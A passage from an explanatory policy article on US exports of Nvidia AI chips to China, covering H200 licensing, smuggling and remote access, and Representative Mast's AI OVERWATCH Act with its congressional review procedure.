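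The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Beijing required each company to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. AsiaOne's sources said another 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of H200 and related sales for the quarter. If that covered all 600,000 chips, the price would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the normal price. Either Nvidia has not booked most of the chips as sales or the stockpile is smaller than the sources believe. Nvidia's forecast includes no more of these sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips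 to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

So Beijing is rationing American chips to avoid the dependence that Huang and Sacks hope for. It imports some for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserves much of the inference market for Chinese suppliers. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in January that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". If China can import chips on those terms, Washington gives up compute and gets little leverage in return.

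But "totally false" goes too far. American bans helped clear the market for Huawei and gave Beijing a reason to distrust American supply in the first place. Chinese companies also still want Nvidia products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still use Nvidia's software and have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker model that export rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

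Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has, so each H200 sold in China mostly adds to the country's total computing power. Huang and Sacks argue that these sales take business from Huawei and slow it down, but that could happen only if Huawei lacked customers. On Khawam's figures, the full January allowance would have tripled the new compute available to China in 2026, from about 450,000 H200-equivalents to 1.35 million. Even the 200,000 H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to admit would add more than 40%. Huang and Sacks have a better case over a longer period, because guaranteed customers help Huawei finance new factories, although Beijing is guaranteeing those customers whether or not Nvidia sells to China.

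Mast's prediction that free sales would let China overtake America is harder to judge. Khawam thought 900,000 H200-equivalents would be enough to train models that match or exceed the best American systems of early 2026. American developers would meanwhile be training newer models on Blackwell chips. Truly free sales would remove that advantage too, and the outcome would then depend on money, electricity and engineering talent. China might well overtake America in those conditions if Beijing let the chips in, but the evidence on chips isn't enough to call that likely.

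### Smuggling, distillation and remote access

After a classified briefing with the CIA, the National Security Agency and two government departments, Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said that export controls had strengthened America's advantage. According to the committee, they accused China of trying to "cheat and steal its way to winning" through smuggling, distillation and remote access to US technology. There is public evidence about each method.

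Smuggling is the best documented. In October 2026 a Chinese university with deep military ties bought H200s despite being on a US export blacklist, according to procurement records described in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (AsiaOne, 2026). When Mast released the licence records in November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said they included requests by Nvidia to sell through "possible chip-smuggling fronts". A licence request does not show that the intermediary smuggled anything.

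Prices give a rough idea of the scale. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. Buyers would not pay so much if smugglers could bring in enough chips to meet demand. Beijing's import limits also push up the H200's price, so the Blackwell price is the better sign that US controls are having an effect.

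Mast blames the Commerce Department for part of the problem and told Axios that Jeffrey Kessler had ignored cases of smuggling. The department replied that Kessler had made controls stronger than ever and that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The higher penalties show that enforcement has increased, but not what share of the smuggling it catches.

On 26 March 2026, Mast's committee approved the Chip Security Act, introduced by Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan. The bill would have Commerce set standards for security mechanisms on exported advanced chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Moolenaar said one such mechanism is location verification. A chip can, for example, exchange coded messages with servers at known places, and the response time limits how far away the chip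 can be. If a chip licensed for Malaysia responded too slowly to be there, investigators would have a reason to look for it. Mast said that if America is going to export such chips, "we need confidence" that China's military will not get them.

Location checks do nothing to stop distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs access to the stronger model and enough compute to train its own, but it avoids much of the trial and error. Moolenaar's committee has accused DeepSeek of stealing intellectual property from American AI companies. It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress, partly because researchers can rarely tell from a model's abilities where its training data came from.

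Distillation complicates Mast's argument, because the more China gains by copying American models, the less its progress depends on chips and the less a chip ban can slow it. But copying helps a developer catch up more than it helps it pull ahead, which would be consistent with China staying several months behind year after year. American AI companies can make copying harder by watching for suspicious accounts and restricting access, neither of which has much to do with export licensing.

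A Chinese company can avoid both governments' controls by renting remote access to Blackwells in a third country. It needs no export licence of its own and no import permit from Beijing, and a location check would find the chips where they are supposed to be. Nvidia tried to limit this in early November by telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Those companies can still earn nearly half their revenue from Chinese customers.

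Commerce went further when it issued its remote access rule on 16 November. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing a loophole that he said China had exploited "for years". The rule's licensing threshold of roughly 570 chips suits the aim of stopping large training runs, which need thousands of chips working closely together. It would not stop a customer who needs only a few dozen. The Chinese military laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s in 2025 could rent that many from a data centre and stay far below the threshold, although other rules forbid sellers from knowingly supplying a military user.

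## Why does Mast want Congress to share control of chip exports, and what would his bill change?

Mast holds that "technologies that shift military power require congressional oversight", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). Congress has reviewed major arms sales since 1976 but has no such review for chips. When his committee voted on the bill, Mast asked why members would not want to know "what the AI arms dealers want to sell" to adversaries, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*.

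The bill is narrower than the principle because it covers only powerful AI chips and a short list of countries. It also leaves licensing with the Commerce Department instead of moving chips to the State Department's munitions list. It mainly borrows one procedure from arms-sales law, in which the executive branch notifies Congress and then waits.

### What the committee approved

Mast announced the bill on 19 December 2025, a day after its official introduction, according to U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2025). The committee approved an amended version on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted against it, and Darrell Issa of California, also a Republican, voted present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign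 Affairs*.

The amended bill would change the rules as follows, on Khawam's reading of the text:

| Export | Policy since January 2026 | Under the committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| H200 or MI325X to China | BIS decides case by case and need not tell Congress | BIS decides, then gives Congress 30 days' notice before approving |
| Blackwell to China | BIS bars it, but can change its own rule | BIS must refuse, with no waiver |
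| A new chip of about H200 power to China | BIS decides case by case if the chip is under its limits | BIS must refuse if the chip first went on the market after 1 January 2026 |
| An American cloud company's own chips to a country not on the list | Often needs a licence | Needs fewer licences if the company qualifies and keeps control of the chips |

The rule on new chips would stop Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20 to fit under the limits. The H20 itself probably falls below the bill's processing thresholds, though its memory bandwidth might still bring it under review.

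The provision on cloud companies would let a company such as Microsoft or Amazon skip some of the licensing for shipments to allies and partners if it met ownership and security standards. Even a shipment to a close ally can need a complicated licence, and supporters worry that delays will push those countries towards Chinese suppliers.

The bill would also cancel every existing licence for these chips in the listed countries. BIS would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for keeping the US lead over China. For at least 24 months after that, Commerce could not change the performance thresholds. It could loosen them later only with the agreement of other agencies, 30 days' consultation with Congress, an updated strategy and a finding that national security would not suffer.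 Because BIS could not approve new licences without the first strategy, an administration that wanted to sell chips would have a good reason to write it quickly.

The December text already had the 30-day review, the strategy requirement and the help for allies. The requirement to refuse exports of Blackwell-class chips came later, as part of a deal with Democrats. In Khawam's account, this ban has no end date, but Commerce could raise the thresholds after a minimum of two years. Axios used "two-year ban" as shorthand.

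The list of countries also changed. The December version covered China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela. According to Khawam, the January version drops Venezuela but lets the secretary of state add other countries under a US arms embargo. Mast said the administration had given technical help with the amended text, which does not necessarily mean it supports the text.

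### One licence, step by step

Suppose Nvidia holds a licence to send 75,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, as many as BIS approved for Alibaba. The licence ends on the day the bill becomes law, and Nvidia can't ship any chips it has not yet sent.

Nvidia applies again, but BIS has to refuse until the administration submits the strategy. If that happens on 1 March, BIS can start approving sales on 15 March. If BIS decides that day that it wants to approve Nvidia's application, it notifies the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, then waits 30 days, or 60 during the summer recess.

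If Congress does nothing, BIS can issue the licence on 14 April. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* described the original proposal as requiring Congress's approval for such sales, but this procedure does not require it.

To stop the sale, Congress has to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The president, whose administration proposed the sale, would probably veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. So 34 senators could save the sale even if every other member of Congress opposed it.

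Had Nvidia asked to send 75,000 Blackwells instead, BIS would have had to refuse at the start, whatever the president wanted.

### Would Congress ever block a sale?

The record on arms sales suggests it rarely would. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, says members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the arms-sale process, and none has ultimately stopped a sale.

Congress has more influence before the formal notice arrives. The State Department usually tells the relevant committees about a planned arms sale in confidence, 20 to 40 days ahead. Staff ask for classified briefings and question who will use the weapons. A committee's chair or senior minority member can object by placing a "hold", and the department generally waits until the dispute is settled. No law requires this, but the department goes along with it because a public fight could damage relations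 with the buyer and provoke Congress into passing stricter laws.

A similar practice for chip sales could matter more than the vote. In the example above, the committee could ask why a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies needs 75,000 H200s. Commerce could then cut the number, add conditions or quietly drop the sale. Even without a hold, Congress would know about the sale a month in advance. How BIS was applying the January rule became public only after ten months and a committee vote.

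But the bill can't create that habit, because holds depend on both branches cooperating, and Khawam doubts that an administration opposed to the whole idea would do so. The arms-sale precedents are also discouraging. The first Trump administration used an emergency waiver to bypass Congress on arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2019, and the second overrode a committee hold in February 2025 to proceed with $8 billion in sales to Israel.

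The provisions that need no further vote would probably have the largest effect in the short run. The bill would cancel the licences for any of the nearly 880,000 chips BIS had approved by May 2026 that have not shipped. Congress would struggle to achieve this through individual votes of disapproval.

Khawam still sees a case for replacing the Blackwell ban with notice and review. Congress is slow to repeal laws, so a statutory ban can outlast the reasons for it. A review process can adapt, and presidents are more likely to cooperate with it. This is a reasonable worry about the 2030s. But Mast has little reason to accept the change now, because for the next few years it would leave the strongest chips under a procedure that has never stopped a determined president.

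Issa's objection was more practical. "Congress is not a good regulator," he told the committee, according to Roll Call. He wanted to move the review to the start of the application so it would not delay chip production. An early review would resemble the State Department's informal stage, but Congress would be judging a sale before BIS had finished checking the buyer.

### The fight over presidential power

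David Sacks was the bill's most prominent critic in the administration. In January he shared a post on X with the comment "Correct." The post said that the bill handicapped Trump's ability to position the United States against China, and alleged that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it. Mast replied that Sacks could advise the president to sell H200s to China if he liked, but that he himself advised the opposite.

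Mast has tried to present the bill as a continuation of Trump's policy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) notes that the bill would write security conditions from the administration's H200 rule into law. Mast also opposed a Democratic amendment stating that H200 sales to China endanger national security, saying it would "disregard" the conditions on those sales. The committee rejected the amendment along party lines. Mast's opposition is hard to reconcile with his advice to Trump, but it spared Republicans a direct vote against the president's decision.

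About a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days, including Laura Loomer and Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. Several said it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China. Their posts shared phrases, and two had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before.

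Mast accused Jensen Huang and his "paid minions" of being behind the posts. Huang had publicly opposed the bill, but Model Republic did not identify who paid for the campaign, if anyone did, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. The shared typo is good evidence that people copied from a common text, but it does not show who wrote that text.

Congress could only block a sale that the administration had already decided to approve, so the "greenlight" claim gets the procedure wrong. A better version of the objection is that whichever party ran the committees would have the power to receive notices, ask questions and place holds, and a hostile majority could use it to obstruct a president for partisan reasons. Congressional review of arms sales carries the same risk, and presidents of both parties have worked under it for fifty years.

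Critics' constitutional objection, that the bill intrudes on the president's authority over foreign affairs, is weaker. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", and presidents control exports mainly under laws that Congress has passed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without sending the measure to the president. A joint resolution of disapproval meets that requirement because the president can veto it, although the veto also makes disapproval very hard to achieve.

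The Blackwell ban also has a close precedent. In 1998, worried that American satellite technology was reaching China, Congress used the annual defence bill to reclassify commercial satellites as defence articles. This moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department, a bigger step than Mast proposes. The precedent is better evidence that Congress has the authority to impose such controls than that they are good policy. American satellite makers complained for years that they were losing foreign customers because of the rules, and Congress did not let the president relax them until it passed a law in December 2012.

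### Mast's case against the Commerce Department

Mast's opinion of BIS reversed in a year. In December 2025 he spoke approvingly of a private briefing from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau. In an interview published on 3 December 2026, he told Caputo and Curi that he thought Kessler was "the one that's guilty in all of this." He said Kessler "did everything that he could to help" Nvidia evade export controls and had "outsourced" his oversight to the company.

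The Commerce Department disputes these allegations, citing a jump in penalties. That increase reasonably counters the charge that BIS is lax in general, but it does little to rebut the charge of favouring Nvidia, because a total does not show which companies paid.

Much of the dispute concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. In November, Huang temporarily stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Mast told Axios that this was one of the smallest parts of the affair. He was more concerned about Huang's ties to people connected to Chinese research labs, including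 the founder of Alibaba Cloud, but these ties do not show that Nvidia broke export rules.

Some of the criticism of Commerce comes from inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several departments had supported putting Megaspeed on an export control list for months, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to AP's *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). His account is better evidence of delay than Mast's word alone, since Bessent has no obvious interest in helping a congressional inquiry, but it does not explain the delay. Bessent also said Trump had made clear that China should not get Nvidia chips above the H100, which is hard to reconcile with the H200 approvals.

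Caputo and Curi report that the Commerce Department had spent months investigating chip smuggling to China when Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, intervened and invoked Kessler's name in a way that raised suspicions of interference. If Kessler was trying to suppress the case, he failed, because it went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but the intervention may have slowed it.

Huang answered questions under oath for nearly twelve hours on 1 December, and Teter followed the next day. Mast called Huang's testimony "unbelievable" and Teter "beyond forthright". On 4 December Mast and Moolenaar released Huang's transcript with a list of thirteen highlights, in which the House Foreign Affairs Committee counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or about one every three minutes. The count means little by itself because it includes both details anyone might forget and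 facts a chief executive should know.

The individual passages are more useful, though the chairmen's headings describe Huang's answers rather than quote them. The chairmen say he had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but could not recall the details, and did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train models on Blackwells. They also say he thought selling Blackwells to China would be good for America. That is consistent with his assurance about not selling China the most advanced chips only if he meant Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

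None of the thirteen highlights mentions Kessler. The chairmen chose them to show Huang in a bad light, so they would surely have included an admission that Kessler had helped Nvidia get around the rules. Teter may have said more. Mast had also asked Kessler to appear at a hearing on 3 December, according to *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

### The defence bill and the new Congress

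The AI OVERWATCH Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Congress has passed a version of this defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members often attach measures that might not pass alone.

This route failed for a similar bill in 2025. The GAIN AI Act, from Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling to China. The Senate passed it as part of its defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. In June 2026 Mast gave another reason for slow progress. He told an audience at the Hudson Institute that Congress is an "old dog" and that many members do not understand AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *JUST IN*, 2026).

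Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Mast offered his text as an amendment to the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Beijing denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

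The Nvidia scandal gave the measures new momentum. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he saw "a developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China. Not all Republicans agreed. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for leaving the provisions out of the bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill and that negotiators needed only Scott's approval. Scott then opened a hearing at which Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill, "and now you're saying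 you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

As Faisal describes it, the deal would ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months, six months less than Mast's committee wanted, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. The package includes the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to limit sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Leaders had not released the final text by 4 December. Faisal does not mention the provisions cancelling existing licences and freezing new ones. Without them, the bill would do much less to stop H200 sales that BIS has already approved.

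Attaching the measures to the defence bill also makes them harder to veto, because Trump would have to reject the whole bill. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over other issues, and Congress overrode him. Later resolutions against individual chip sales would not have that protection.

If the chip measures drop out again, Mast's bill will expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027 and have to be reintroduced. Democrats take control of the House that month, so Mast will lose the committee chairmanship whether or not the measures pass. If they do pass, the notices will go to a committee chaired by a Democrat, as the influencers warned. But the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, introduced a bill in December 2025 to ban H200 sales to China outright, and he supported Mast's bill while wishing it went further. Democrats are therefore more likely to object to these sales than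 to encourage them, though they too would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.
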